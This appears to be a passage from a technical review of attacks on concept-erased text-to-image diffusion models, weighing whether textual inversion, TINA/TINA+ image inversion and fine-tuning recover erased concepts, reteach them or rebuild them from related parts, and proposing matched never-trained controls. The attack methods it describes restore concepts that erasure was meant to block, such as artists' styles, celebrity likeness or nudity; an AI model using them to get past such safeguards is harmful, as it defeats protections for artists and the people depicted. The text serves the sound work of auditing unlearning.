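The first factor on the right is how much more often the attack succeeds on models that have the concept than on models that lack it. The second is how plausible residual knowledge was beforehand. Suppose the odds start even and the attack works on nine in ten models that have the concept. If it works on only one in ten that lack it, success raises the probability of residual knowledge from 50 to 90 percent. If it works on eight in ten that lack it, success raises the probability only to about 53 percent.

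To infer $K$, that the model kept the concept, from $S$, the attack's success, Pham and colleagues need $P(S\mid\neg K)$ to be small. Trabucco and colleagues assume that erasure made $K$ false, and infer from their success that $P(S\mid\neg K)$ is large. Each group's assumption contradicts the other's conclusion. DA-Fusion did not learn an unseen concept if the erased model kept the cat, and a successful concept inversion doesn't prove persistence if the model had lost it. Part of the cat may also be in the weights and part in the vector, but then neither conclusion holds as stated. More attacks on erased models won't settle the matter, because they don't measure $P(S\mid\neg K)$. Measuring it requires a model that everyone agrees lacks the concept.

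### Relearning, reactivation and recovery

Researchers seldom argue the teaching view at length, and it mostly appears in their choice of words or as a caveat. Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, consistently write that erased models "re-learn" a concept. They propose to immunise a generator before release by changing its weights so that later attempts to adapt it fail. Their training alternates between adapting the model to the unwanted concept, as an attacker would, and changing the weights so that this adaptation goes badly. They classify restoring erased concepts, copying an artist's style and learning a user's personal objects as malicious adaptation.

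This grouping doesn't help much as evidence about erased models, though it makes sense for a defender, since the unwanted picture is the same wherever it came from. Zheng and Yeh tested ten erased objects using LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds a small trainable correction to the weights. Three passes over twenty pictures raised accuracy on the erased objects from 1.3 to 45.5 percent, and immunisation held it to 2.2 percent. But because LoRA changes the weights, the pictures could have taught the model the concept again. Zheng and Yeh tested textual inversion only on new personal objects, in a model from which they had erased nothing.

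Other researchers describe similar procedures as recovery. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) uses DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method for adding new subjects to a generator, and calls the outcome reactivation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes concept inversion as retrieving erased concepts, and *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) classifies it under "concept reactivation attacks". These terms imply that the concept survived erasure, and papers on erasure seldom justify using them.

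Explicit doubts come mainly from work on a related attack that optimises the starting noise instead of a word's embedding. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) concedes that such inversion may seem too powerful for the purpose. *TINA* (2026) nevertheless calls a successful reconstruction "definitive proof" that visual knowledge persists. Five months later, *TINA+* (2026) rejected that inference because one form of the procedure can produce recognisable targets even from a randomly initialised network.

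### Rebuilding from parts

The rebuilding view falls between recovery and teaching: the erased model has lost the concept but kept many related ones, and the attack combines those. No published experiment traces this process for a garbage truck, but it is easy to imagine.

Take the ESD model that Pham and colleagues attacked. Asked for a garbage truck by name, it drew one in 0.8 percent of images, and after the attack in 57.0 percent. Suppose that the edit destroyed everything the model had learned specifically about garbage trucks. It can still draw trucks, bins and landfill sites. The attacker supplies thirty photographs, and the optimiser looks for a vector that reduces the error on them:

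1. A vector that evokes a heavy truck removes a large part of the error, because the cab, the wheels and the road take up much of each photograph.
2. Shifting the vector so that it also evokes a bin gives the truck a boxy metal body with an opening at the back.
3. A touch of landfill adds refuse, dull colours and a plausible setting.

The result is a truck with a bin for a body, standing among rubbish. Such a picture might well pass, because the classifier only has to score "garbage truck" higher than its other labels. A style could come back the same way. Thick paint, short curved strokes and strong contrasts of blue and yellow each occur in the work of many painters, so a model that has lost Van Gogh's style can still combine them.

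The architecture allows mixtures of this kind. The keys and values in cross-attention are linear functions of the text embedding, so a text embedding halfway between those for "truck" and "bin" yields values halfway between theirs. The text encoder that produces this embedding is not linear, so averaging the two words' token embeddings may not work, but the optimiser can search for a vector that does.

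Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, come closest to stating this view. They observe that erased models relearn a concept when fine-tuned, and attribute this partly to harmless related concepts that the model kept, such as "skin" after "nudity" is erased. Their defence makes these related concepts break down during relearning. If $g_f$ is the gradient of the loss on the erased concept and $g_r$ is the gradient on the retained ones, then a small step that improves the erased concept also improves the retained ones when $g_f^{T}g_r$ is positive. Gao and colleagues train the model to make this product negative, so that relearning the erased concept damages the retained concepts.

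The defence could in principle test the rebuilding view, since relearning should stall once the parts are gone. But its training objective also shrinks $g_f$ itself, which slows relearning whatever happens to the neighbours, so a model's resistance would not show that relearning depends on the parts. The attacker also changes the model's weights, whereas concept inversion optimises only one vector, so the evidence doesn't carry over to embeddings even though the idea does.

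Rebuilding differs from recovery in where the model learned the parts. If it learned what a rear hopper looks like from pictures of garbage trucks, that is residual knowledge. If it learned this from skips and cement mixers, the attack has rebuilt the truck. The weights don't record where knowledge came from, so examining the erased model alone won't always distinguish the two cases. Comparing it with a model never trained on garbage trucks can, because that model must have learned whatever it knows about hoppers elsewhere.

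### What each view predicts

If the attack recovers an erased concept, it should fail on a model that was never trained on that concept, or produce at most a vague resemblance, because there is nothing to recover. If it teaches the concept anew, it should work about as well as it does on erased models. If it rebuilds the concept from parts, success should depend on the concept. The attack should produce garbage trucks from a model that can generate trucks and bins, but fail for a concept with no parts that the model has learned.

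Some erasure methods make the generator worse at everything, and these are often the ones that withstand the attack. Lu and colleagues found that textual inversion brought back the erased concept in only 0.6 percent of images after gradient ascent, compared with 71.2 percent after UCE. But accuracy on unrelated concepts was 52.2 percent after gradient ascent and 75.0 percent after UCE. In Zheng and Yeh's test, immunisation similarly lowered accuracy on the other objects from 70.6 to 49.3 percent. Lu and colleagues take resistance as a sign of thorough removal. On the teaching view, a damaged generator is harder to teach any concept, so its resistance doesn't show that the edit removed anything in particular. Because it matters which abilities were damaged, the table below treats general damage and the loss of related concepts separately.

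A very short prompt, say three ordinary words, can supply little information. Three words from a vocabulary of about 50,000 entries carry less than 50 bits, far too few to describe an unfamiliar object. But they may be enough to point to something the model already has, or to name three parts of it.

| Test | Recovery view | Teaching view | Rebuilding view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-trained model, otherwise competent | Fails | Succeeds about as often as on an erased model | Succeeds if the model knows the parts |
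| Erased model with general damage | Succeeds as far as the concept survived | Fails as general ability declines | Succeeds as far as the parts survived |
| Erased model that has also lost the related concepts | Still succeeds if the concept survived | Still succeeds if general ability is intact | Fails |
| Very short prompt of ordinary words | Can succeed if the edit missed that wording | Fails | Can succeed, though crudely, if the words name the parts |

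These predictions assume pure versions of the views, and real results will mostly fall somewhere in between. An attack might succeed in 60 percent of images on an erased model and 20 percent on a model never trained on the concept. The 20 percent would estimate what the vector and related concepts achieve without residual knowledge, and the 40-point difference would be the evidence for recovery, provided the two models were otherwise equally good. The answer may also vary with the concept. A control run on garbage trucks, which have obvious parts, wouldn't necessarily hold for a particular actor's face, which doesn't have them.

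## Textual inversion on models that never saw the concept

Pham and colleagues' two negative controls are the most direct test of whether textual inversion needs a model that has learned the concept. Other researchers have tried textual inversion on material unfamiliar to the model, mostly to make training images for classifiers, and some of their results are relevant to the same question.

### Film characters and a missing digit

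The first control uses the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 and four film characters. Pham and colleagues searched for the characters in LAION-5B, the public collection of more than five billion captioned images that Stable Diffusion's training data came from. Their search tool returns the images whose CLIP embeddings are closest to that of an example image. Sonic and Miles Morales appeared many times, with many duplicates, while Gwen Stacy appeared a few times and Spiderman 2099 not at all. Pham and colleagues attribute his absence to his film coming out after LAION-5B. They then ran textual inversion for each character and report that it worked "significantly worse" for Gwen Stacy and Spiderman 2099 than for the other two.

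The evidence for this is a figure of sample images, with no success rate or similarity score. A "worse" result might still count as a success, since a Spiderman 2099 with a muddled costume could pass a test as lenient as the classifier used in the object experiments. If the attack partly works on a character the model was never trained on, then some of its success on erased models may not require residual knowledge either.

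The four characters also differ in more than how common they are. Sonic is a blue hedgehog with a simple outline, which may be easier to capture in one vector than a patterned costume, whatever the model trained on. Miles Morales is a fairer comparison, since he, Gwen Stacy and Spiderman 2099 belong to the same series of animated films and wear variations on one costume. But Spiderman 2099 may still have come out worse because he is harder to draw, and testing a single model can't rule that out. Testing a later generator, trained on images from after the film, could have. The search probably means that LAION-5B has few pictures like the film's version of Spiderman 2099, not that it has none of him, because he has been a comic-book character since 1992.

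The second control avoids these difficulties by keeping the concept fixed and changing the model. Pham and colleagues trained two diffusion models from scratch on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained one on all ten digits and the other on every digit except 0. Textual inversion of the digit 0 worked worse on the model trained without zeros. This is the right kind of comparison because only the training data differ. Unfortunately, the paper again shows the result only in a figure, although a digit classifier could easily have turned the same images into a percentage.

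The result is hard to carry over to Stable Diffusion because a model trained on nine digits has few parts to build from. It has learned the loops in 6, 8 and 9, but every training image contained one digit, so it never had to combine shapes on request. Stable Diffusion trained on captions that combine objects, materials and places in many ways. A vector might therefore fail to produce a zero in the small model but still produce a garbage truck in a large one that had never trained on garbage trucks. On the other hand, a zero is much simpler to describe than a truck, which could make it easier to produce. I don't see how to tell from the digits alone which difference matters more.

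Across the two papers, Pham and colleagues had every kind of model that a proper test on digits requires, but they never ran the same attack on all of them. The task-vector experiment on digits had a model with the 0 erased but none trained without zeros, and the 2023 control had the reverse.

The two controls are evidence against the most extreme version of the teaching view, that a generator's training history makes no difference to the attack. They don't show how large the difference is. Without a success rate for the never-trained model, we can't calculate how much a successful attack should raise the probability that an erased model still has some knowledge of the concept.

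### A weed seen from the air

Trabucco and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a concept that they did not need to erase. They used drones to photograph leafy spurge, an invasive weed, from above in the western United States, then searched for "a drone image of leafy spurge" with the same kind of retrieval tool that Pham and colleagues used. The first twenty results included side-view close-ups of other plants in the genus. The first picture of leafy spurge was the 35th result, and no result showed a view from above. Stable Diffusion also could not generate the aerial view from the plant's name. Yet after textual inversion, the images it generated improved a spurge classifier more than flipping and rotating the photographs did.

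But their method, DA-Fusion, started each image from a noisy photograph of the plant, as it did for the erased classes. In the main experiments, they chose the amount of noise at random from four levels. At the lower levels much of the photograph survives, so even a poor vector would give an aerial view with something like spurge in it. At the highest level almost nothing survives, so the picture has to come from the vector and the model's weights. Those images, about a quarter of the total, would have made a reasonable test of the teaching view, but Trabucco and colleagues mixed the images from all four levels and measured only how well a classifier learned from the mixture.

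One comparison partly isolates the vector's contribution. In the runs without erasure, Trabucco and colleagues gave the rival method, Real Guidance, the neutral prompt "a photo", and DA-Fusion did better on all their datasets. So the spurge vector probably added something that the photographs alone did not, although DA-Fusion's varied noise may explain part of the gain.

Textual inversion may have added only a little. From the air, flowering spurge is a patch of yellowish green in grassland, and Stable Diffusion must have trained on plenty of aerial photographs and yellow-flowered plants. Even a clear success at generating spurge from pure noise would therefore have fit the rebuilding and teaching views equally well.

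### A generator trained only on photographs

The strongest negative control for artistic styles is Blank Canvas Diffusion, a generator with the same basic design as Stable Diffusion 1.4 but trained on practically no paintings. Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) built it for *Opt-In Art*, a project about copyright and consent, to test whether a generator must train on paintings before it can pick up a painter's style from a few examples.

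The researchers removed images whose captions contained words such as "painting" or "sculpture", then images that CLIP rated as too similar to a list of art terms. This left 9.11 million captioned photographs. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 10,000 and found some kind of artwork in 71 images, mostly sculptures and logos, but no paintings. By the usual rule for zero counts, up to 3 in 10,000 images could still be paintings, or about 2,700 in the whole set. The researchers estimate that Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained on over 191 million images of art. They also replaced its CLIP text encoder, which was trained on captioned pictures and might bring in visual knowledge of art, with BERT, a language model trained only on text.

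Next they taught this model the styles of 17 artists by training a LoRA adapter on the U-Net with 9 to 50 paintings per artist. The adapted model scored 0.34 on an automatic measure of style, against 0.22 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name, and 76.2 percent of participants in a user study preferred its pictures for style. A generator with almost no art in its training data can thus learn a painter's style from a few paintings. But the adapter changes the weights, which Pham and colleagues don't allow their attacker to do, so this success doesn't count against the recovery view.

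The adapter results show that the model needed little correction. An adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, scored higher on style than one of rank 64 (0.29 against 0.21). But even a rank-1 adapter adds trainable parameters to many layers of the U-Net, which forms the image, while textual inversion can only change the text encoder's input.

In an appendix, Ren and colleagues also report running textual inversion alone on the photograph-only model, as Pham and colleagues had suggested, with the same Van Gogh paintings they had used for the adapter. The vector failed to produce his style, whereas textual inversion on Stable Diffusion 1.4 succeeded. They took the failure as confirmation that their model had no prior knowledge of art.

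For the dispute about erasure, the inversion run serves as a negative control, because the filtering already establishes that the model trained on almost no paintings. The attack failed on this model. Any paintings that slipped through the filter could only have helped the attack, so they would make its failure stronger evidence. The model was capable of drawing such pictures, since it did so once it had the adapter. StyleAligned and StyleID, two other methods that leave the weights unchanged, also struggled on it. StyleAligned, which carries over the style of a reference image during sampling, scored 0.47 on Stable Diffusion and only 0.22 on the photograph-only model.

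This is probably the best evidence against the teaching view for styles, but it covers only one painter and offers pictures with no success rate. The two generators also differ in more than their exposure to art. Stable Diffusion was trained on 600 million images, and on a standard test set its pictures were closer to real photographs (a Fréchet distance of 12.5 against 23.6, where lower is better). The photograph-only model also has a different text encoder, and textual inversion may work badly with it for any concept. Trying textual inversion on something the model had learned, such as a barn, would have tested this. Ren and colleagues did teach it a particular barn, but they used DreamBooth, which changes the model's weights.

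Another limitation, which matters more for erased models, is that Ren and colleagues removed nearly all painting, not just Van Gogh's. Gal and colleagues reported that textual inversion captured the style of an artist they described as unknown to their model, which had presumably trained on many other painters. Both results make sense if textual inversion can assemble a new style from styles the model has learned, but can't create one in a model that has learned none. A model from which a developer has erased Van Gogh can still imitate Monet or Gauguin, so in this respect it is more like Gal and colleagues' model than the photograph-only one. The control therefore doesn't rule out the view that textual inversion rebuilds the erased style. Testing that view would require a generator trained on every painter except Van Gogh.

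### Medical scans

Medical imaging offers the clearest case of textual inversion making a generator draw something it could not draw by name. In *Medical diffusion on a budget*, de Wilde, Saha and colleagues (2023) asked Stable Diffusion 2.0 for a prostate MRI scan and got images that only vaguely resembled medical scans. They then learned one placeholder word from scans of healthy patients and another from scans of patients with cancer, keeping all the model's weights frozen.

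To check that the generated scans showed the disease and not just the look of a scan, the researchers trained a cancer classifier on 2,000 of them and tested it on real scans. It reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.766, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.780 for a classifier trained on 200 real scans. A radiologist who compared pairs of images without knowing their source preferred the scans from Stable Diffusion to those from a fine-tuned rival generator in 36 of 50 cases.

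So textual inversion can apparently teach a frozen model a good deal. But de Wilde and colleagues gave it far more to work with than Pham and colleagues did:

| | Concept inversion of an object | Prostate MRI |
|---|---|---|
| Example images | 30 | 100 per class |
| Vectors per placeholder word | 1 | 64 |
| Optimisation steps | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Images per step | 4 | 1 |

De Wilde and colleagues got much worse results with fewer example images or fewer vectors. With 5 or 10 images the scans looked very unrealistic, and a classifier trained on scans from the 10-image vectors scored 0.562, barely better than guessing. With 8 or 16 vectors the anatomy was wrong, especially the bladder. They did not test fewer than 8 vectors, though an ordinary concept inversion uses only one. An attack's success is weaker evidence of residual knowledge when the attack uses more images, vectors or training steps.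 An audit that allowed 64 vectors and 50,000 steps could well produce a false finding of residual knowledge for something the model had never learned.

We also can't be sure that prostate scans were missing from the training data, since LAION-5B may well contain some. The model fails when prompted with the name, but this shows only that the name doesn't produce the concept, which is also true of every model from which a developer has successfully erased something. If the training data did include prostate scans, the vectors might partly be recovering what the model learned from them.

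Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting Pretrained Vision-Language Foundational Models to Medical Imaging Domains*, used a smaller budget and, unusually, measured how often it worked. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 five chest X-rays without findings and five with a pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The unmodified model already drew rough chest X-rays on request, but it could not add the effusion. For each method they generated 50 images that should show an effusion and 50 that should not, and ran a classifier trained on real X-rays:

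| Method | Effusion detected where requested | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, asked by name | 10% | 0.51 |
| Textual inversion | 24% | 0.74 |
| Fine-tuning the U-Net | 90% | 0.98 |

Here textual inversion produced the finding in 24 percent of the images, more than the original model's 10 percent but less than a change to the weights could achieve. That figure isn't a reliable estimate for garbage trucks, since an effusion is a subtle feature and fifty images are few. But it shows why the missing numbers in the controls by Pham and colleagues matter. A result like this would look "significantly worse" in a figure and still be well above zero.

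### Controls from 2025 and 2026

*UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025) compares erased models with models trained without the concept, although it uses a different attack. Mandal and Gottwald erased a digit from generators of MNIST images, and features such as eyeglasses from generators trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. For comparison, they trained other models on the same data without the erased class, then measured how quickly each model learned the class when trained on the missing images.

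On CelebA, the erased model regained the class faster than the comparison model learned it, so Mandal and Gottwald concluded that the weights still encoded it. On MNIST, the erased model was slower, and they concluded that the erasure had worked. This training changes the weights, so both models can eventually learn the class, and the evidence is the difference in speed. One could measure textual inversion the same way, by counting the steps until a given share of images shows the concept.

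On MNIST, the erased model learned the digit more slowly than the comparison model. If the edit had only removed the digit, the two should have learned it at about the same speed. The edit must have done something more, perhaps leaving the weights in a state from which the digit is harder to learn. An erased model can thus differ from a never-trained one even if it has kept nothing of the concept, so comparing the two directly doesn't separate what remains of the concept from the side effects of the edit.

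More recent audits use other controls. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) record how the original model's internal activations differ between prompts that name the concept and otherwise identical prompts that name something else, such as "dog" instead of "cat". They add a simplified form of this difference to the erased model's activations while it generates an image. As a control, they assign the same values to randomly chosen features. In a UCE model with cats erased, adding the simplified difference brought back cats in 76 percent of images, while the random control brought them back in none.

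This rules out the possibility that any disturbance of that size would bring back a cat, but the direction itself might still describe a cat well enough for a model that had never trained on cats to generate one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this, and list synthesis of the concept from the supplied information among the possible explanations. Optimisation-based audits usually use a model known to have the concept as their reference point. Lu and colleagues, for example, compare their seven erased models with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. This comparison shows how well an attack can do on a model that has the concept, but not how well it would do on one with no residual knowledge of it.

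No published study appears to have run concept inversion on both an erased text-to-image model and a matched one trained without the concept. Cost is an obvious reason. *eval-unlearn* (2026) calls retraining on curated data expensive and often ineffective, because models can compose what they have learned. This explanation is close to the rebuilding view. If a model trained without garbage trucks can still compose one, the matched model is a more informative control, because the attack's success rate on it would measure how much composition contributes.

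### The missing experiment

The experiment needs three generators with the same architecture, autoencoder, text encoder and number of training steps. The first is trained on the full dataset. The second is trained on the same dataset, except that every image of one concept, such as a garbage truck, is replaced with a different image. The third is a copy of the first with that concept erased.

1. Remove the concept from the second dataset by checking images as well as captions, since a garbage truck in the background of a street scene may not appear in the caption. Inspect a random sample afterwards, as Ren and colleagues did. Trucks, bins and landfill sites stay in.
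2. Ask all three models for the concept by name, to confirm that only the original draws it.
3. Run textual inversion on each with the same thirty photographs, the same starting vector, one vector of the same length, and the same learning rate and number of steps. None of the photographs may come from the training data.
4. Repeat the inversion from several random seeds. Five hundred images from a single vector tell how reliable that vector is, not how reliably the attack finds one.
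5. Score the images with the same classifier, and have people check a sample for trucks that only the classifier would accept.

Step 3 should record success at several points during the optimisation as well as at the end. *SuMa* (2025) shows images from successive stages of textual inversion on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Early vectors contain little or no information, middle ones capture the concept's general meaning, and later ones come much closer to the particular target. If the attack ran for 5,000 steps on the erased model and 1,000 on the model never trained on the concept, a difference in success might reflect only the extra steps.

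Let $a$, $n$ and $e$ be the attack success rates on the original, never-trained and erased models. A useful summary is

$$r=\frac{e-n}{a-n}$$

which is the share of the original model's advantage over the never-trained model that survives erasure. A value near 1 means that the erased model responds to the attack like the original, and a value near 0 that it responds like a model that never learned the concept. If $a$ and $n$ are about equal, $r$ has no meaning, because the attack can't tell a model that has the concept from one that lacks it. In that case even a 90 percent success rate on the erased model would be no evidence of residual knowledge.

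Two additions would make the result easier to interpret. The first is to invert a familiar concept, such as a fire engine, on all three models. If the never-trained model does worse on fire engines too, then it is a weaker generator, or one on which textual inversion works badly, and its failure on garbage trucks means less. The second is to create a fourth model by applying the same erasure method to the never-trained model. This would show how the edit affects the attack when there is no knowledge of garbage trucks to remove. Mandal and Gottwald's MNIST result suggests such a side effect.

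CLIP learned from captioned pictures, very likely including garbage trucks, so a model with a CLIP text encoder probably has some information about them even if its U-Net was never trained on them. Using the same encoder throughout still isolates what the U-Net kept, which matters because most erasure methods edit the U-Net. But if the attack succeeds on the model whose U-Net never saw the concept, the encoder may be part of the reason. Repeating the comparison with a text-only encoder such as BERT would show how much CLIP contributes.

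The training time looks manageable. Ren and colleagues trained their model in 11,432 A100 GPU hours, compared with the 150,000 they give for Stable Diffusion 1.4, so two such models would take about 23,000 hours. Researchers could split twenty concepts into two lists of ten, then train one model without the concepts on the first list and the other without those on the second. Each model would serve as the original for the ten concepts that the other lacks, so any difference in general quality would help the original in half of the comparisons and the never-trained model in the other half. The lists should include concepts with obvious parts and concepts without them, and at least one painter whose contemporaries remain in both datasets. Related concepts, such as garbage trucks and dustbins, should go on different lists, so that removing one doesn't also remove the parts from which an attack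 might rebuild the other.

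## Image inversion on an untrained network

Image inversion has a quantitative negative control, whereas nobody has measured how often textual inversion succeeds on a matched never-trained model. Image inversion leaves the prompt empty and searches for the starting noise from which the erased model will draw a given picture. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues developed one version, *TINA*, and ran the control in *TINA+*.

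### From a picture back to its noise

With a deterministic sampler called DDIM, each starting latent leads to exactly one picture, so one can try to run the sampling steps in reverse. The attacker encodes a picture of the erased concept as a latent $z_0$, then works out which slightly noisier latent the sampler would have turned into it, and so on for fifty steps. An exact reverse step satisfies

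$$z_t=a_t\,z_{t-1}+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$$

where the noise schedule fixes $a_t$, slightly below 1, and $b_t$. The unknown $z_t$ stands on both sides, because the network needs it to predict the noise. Plain DDIM inversion gives the network $z_{t-1}$ instead, and the small errors accumulate. TINA corrects them by adjusting $z_t$ with 25 rounds of gradient descent, until the two sides nearly agree. The last latent, $z_T$, is the seed from which the same model should redraw the picture. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a seed has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, against 768 in a token embedding. It is exactly as large as the compressed picture, and the attacker computes a separate seed for every picture.

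The equation is only the sampling step rearranged. If it holds exactly at every step, the sampler returns to $z_0$ whatever weights the network has. A perfect inversion would therefore succeed on an original, erased or untrained model, and the attack's success depends less on what the network has learned as the attack becomes more accurate.

### Van Gogh from random weights

As a control, Xiang and colleagues gave the U-Net random weights. They inverted fifty pictures in Van Gogh's style and fifty of Taylor Swift, all generated by the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. A style classifier and a celebrity detector judged the results. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

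| Attack on the untrained network | Van Gogh | Taylor Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DDIM inversion | 48 | 86 |
| TINA | 60 | 88 |
| TINA, skipping the first steps | 28 | 60 |
| TINA+ | 0 | 0 |

An untrained U-Net holds no information about any painter or singer, so every success here is a false positive. TINA, the more accurate inversion method, produced more false positives than plain inversion, as expected from the algebra.

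These rates are close to those *TINA* offered as evidence of retained knowledge. For Van Gogh, the attack succeeded in 70 percent of cases on an ESD model and 60 percent on the untrained network. With fifty pictures for each, that gap is about one standard error. On STEREO, which fine-tunes against adversarial prompts, the rate was 44 percent, and the reconstructions often kept a picture's composition but lost the brushwork. Xiang and colleagues suggested that STEREO had partly disrupted the model's knowledge of the style. But the untrained network had no such knowledge and still scored 60 percent, so a low rate on this attack doesn't measure how much an edit removed.

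A simplified case shows how an untrained network can return a picture. Suppose the network always predicted zero noise. The second term of the equation would vanish, and each reverse step would only shrink the latent's values a little. With Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, the seed would be the compressed picture with its values scaled down to roughly 7 percent. The sampler would then scale them back up, and the autoencoder, which is still trained, would turn the result into a recognisable Van Gogh. A real untrained network predicts something other than zero, so the picture comes back less cleanly, but the seed still encodes it.

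### The energy penalty

Xiang and colleagues noticed that seeds from the untrained network were far too small. They call the squared length of a latent, $\lVert z_t\rVert^2$, its energy. The training mixture of picture and noise has the form

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. With $D=16{,}384$ numbers per latent, the energy of such a mixture has the mean and variance

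$$m_t=\bar\alpha_t\lVert z_0\rVert^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)D,\qquad v_t=2(1-\bar\alpha_t)^2D+4\bar\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)\lVert z_0\rVert^2$$

TINA+ measures how many standard deviations a latent lies from this mean, and adds a penalty to the loss when the energy is more than ten standard deviations too low:

$$r_t=\frac{\lVert z_t\rVert^2-m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}},\qquad L_{\text{energy}}=\max(0,\,-r_t-10)^2$$

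At the noisy end, the expected energy is about 16,384 with a standard deviation of about 181, and the penalty begins when the energy is about 11 percent below the expected value. The shrunken copy in the simplified case would lie roughly 90 standard deviations below the mean. TINA+ also skips the first tenth of the reverse steps, where the calculation is least stable, by mixing random noise directly into the picture. This change alone still left false positive rates of 28 and 60 percent, and adding the penalty reduced both to zero.

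The attack still worked on erased models. Across eight erasure methods, TINA+ recovered Van Gogh's style in 46 to 74 percent of cases, with an average of 66.8 percent. The average was 79.25 percent for garbage trucks and 89.5 percent for churches. TINA+ also recovered Taylor Swift's likeness in 96 percent of cases on an ESD model and 94 percent on a STEREO model. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the repaired attack reliably exposes residual knowledge.

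### Whether the penalty repairs the test

Zero successes in fifty attempts is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 6 percent, since at a true rate of 5.8 percent, fifty straight failures would still occur one time in twenty. That upper limit is well below success rates of 46 percent and more, so a larger sample of the same kind would hardly change the argument.

The choice of network matters much more. Xiang and colleagues designed the penalty after seeing the energy collapse in an untrained network, then tested it on the same kind of network. In a trained network, the second term of the reverse step adds predicted noise of about the right size, which makes up for the shrinking. The penalty therefore checks whether the network works as a denoiser at all. Xiang and colleagues report that it stays inactive on the original Stable Diffusion, where TINA+ follows practically the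 same path as the version without it. They take this as a sign that the penalty leaves valid inversions alone, but it would probably stay inactive on any competent generator, including one that was trained normally but never on garbage trucks. They report no run on such a model.

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) came closest to that run in *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, though their aim was to get new kinds of pictures out of a frozen generator. They took a diffusion model trained only on dog faces, inverted a thousand pictures each of churches, bedrooms, human faces and galaxies, and regenerated them. The average pixel error was 0.073 for both dogs and human faces, 0.074 for churches, and 0.067 for galaxies, slightly better than for dogs.

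A test of energy would not have singled out the church seeds. They had about 1 percent more energy than the dog seeds, calculated from the distances and angles that Zhu and colleagues report, and the penalty applies only to seeds with too little energy. The experiment is an imperfect substitute for the missing control, because the dog model worked on full-size images, where a seed has 196,608 numbers, and Zhu and colleagues ran neither TINA+ nor a church classifier. Still, it shows that a trained, working denoiser can reproduce a kind of object it never learned, from seeds of ordinary energy. This is strong evidence that successful image inversion alone can't establish residual knowledge.

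Two further results from the dog model suggest a better test. A linear classifier could tell church seeds from dog seeds with 99 percent accuracy, so the seeds differed in ways that their length doesn't capture. And when Zhu and colleagues added fresh randomness during denoising, an inverted human face gradually turned into a dog, because fresh noise overwrites what the seed carries and the network replaces it with what it has learned. An auditor could add the same amount of randomness to an erased model and to the original, and see whether a garbage truck survives longer in either than in a model trained without garbage trucks. That baseline is needed because a model that can draw trucks and bins, but never learned garbage trucks, may still preserve a garbage truck better than a dog model preserves a face.

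Xiang and colleagues also argue from the network's internal activations. They computed fifty seeds for each of four erased objects on ESD models. The seeds showed little grouping by object, but the activations they produced inside the U-Net formed four distinct clusters. This could mean that the seeds activate stored knowledge of each object, or only that the network responds differently to different pictures as they emerge, as a never-trained model might. Without the same plot for a never-trained model, the clusters don't favour either explanation.

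### How likely the recovered noise is

Before TINA+, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues had already asked whether a recovered seed is one that the sampler might plausibly have drawn by chance. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, they inverted pictures of six concepts on nine kinds of erased model, this time with each picture's caption as the prompt. They scored every seed by its negative log-likelihood under the standard normal distribution, from which the sampler draws its noise:

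$$\mathrm{NLL}(z)=\tfrac{D}{2}\ln(2\pi)+\tfrac12\lVert z\rVert^2$$

The first term is constant, so this score depends only on the energy that TINA+ penalises. Typical noise scores about 23,250. A lower score means a more likely seed, but not necessarily a better one. The most likely seed consists of 16,384 zeros, scores about 15,000 and generates a poor picture. The shrunken Van Gogh from the simplified case would score almost as low. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore measure how far the scores for the erased concept lie from those of typical noise, and divide by the same distance for everyday photographs. A ratio near 1 means that the seeds for the erased concept are about as ordinary as those for the photographs. Successful erasure should produce a high ratio.

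Erasing a concept hardly changed the ratios. For Van Gogh, the ratio was 1.76 on the original model and 1.77 on the ESD model; for garbage trucks, it was 1.98 and 1.86. The classifier recognised Van Gogh's style in 88 percent of the regenerated pictures on both models. Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the methods did not truly erase the concepts, but the scores would also be equal if the measure didn't depend on whether the model had learned the concept. They also suggest that a ratio below 1 means an erased model did not forget. But pictures of the tench, a fish, had a ratio of 0.52 on the original model, so a low ratio can come from the pictures alone.

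Their definition of memory makes the conclusion weaker than it sounds. They count a model as remembering a concept if the model can generate it, whether through training or generalisation. By this definition, the dog model would remember churches if the seeds for church pictures were likely enough. That may be all a developer needs to know about the risk of misuse, but it doesn't settle whether knowledge of an erased concept remains. Their finding that one picture has many seeds doesn't settle this either. Starting from ten unrelated photographs, they found ten well-separated seeds for the same picture, and the original model gave similar results. They take this as a sign that erasure is harder than it looks, but it may equally show how easily a seed can encode a picture.

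Rusanovsky and colleagues ran a test close to a negative control. They cut a picture of a church into small square patches, shuffled them, inverted the shuffled picture on a model with churches erased, and put the regenerated patches back in order. Presumably no generator has learned to draw shuffled churches, so the arrangement of the patches had to come from the seed. The CLIP match with the word "church" was only 10 percent lower than for the intact picture. But the classifier's score fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001, so the attack failed by the usual standard.

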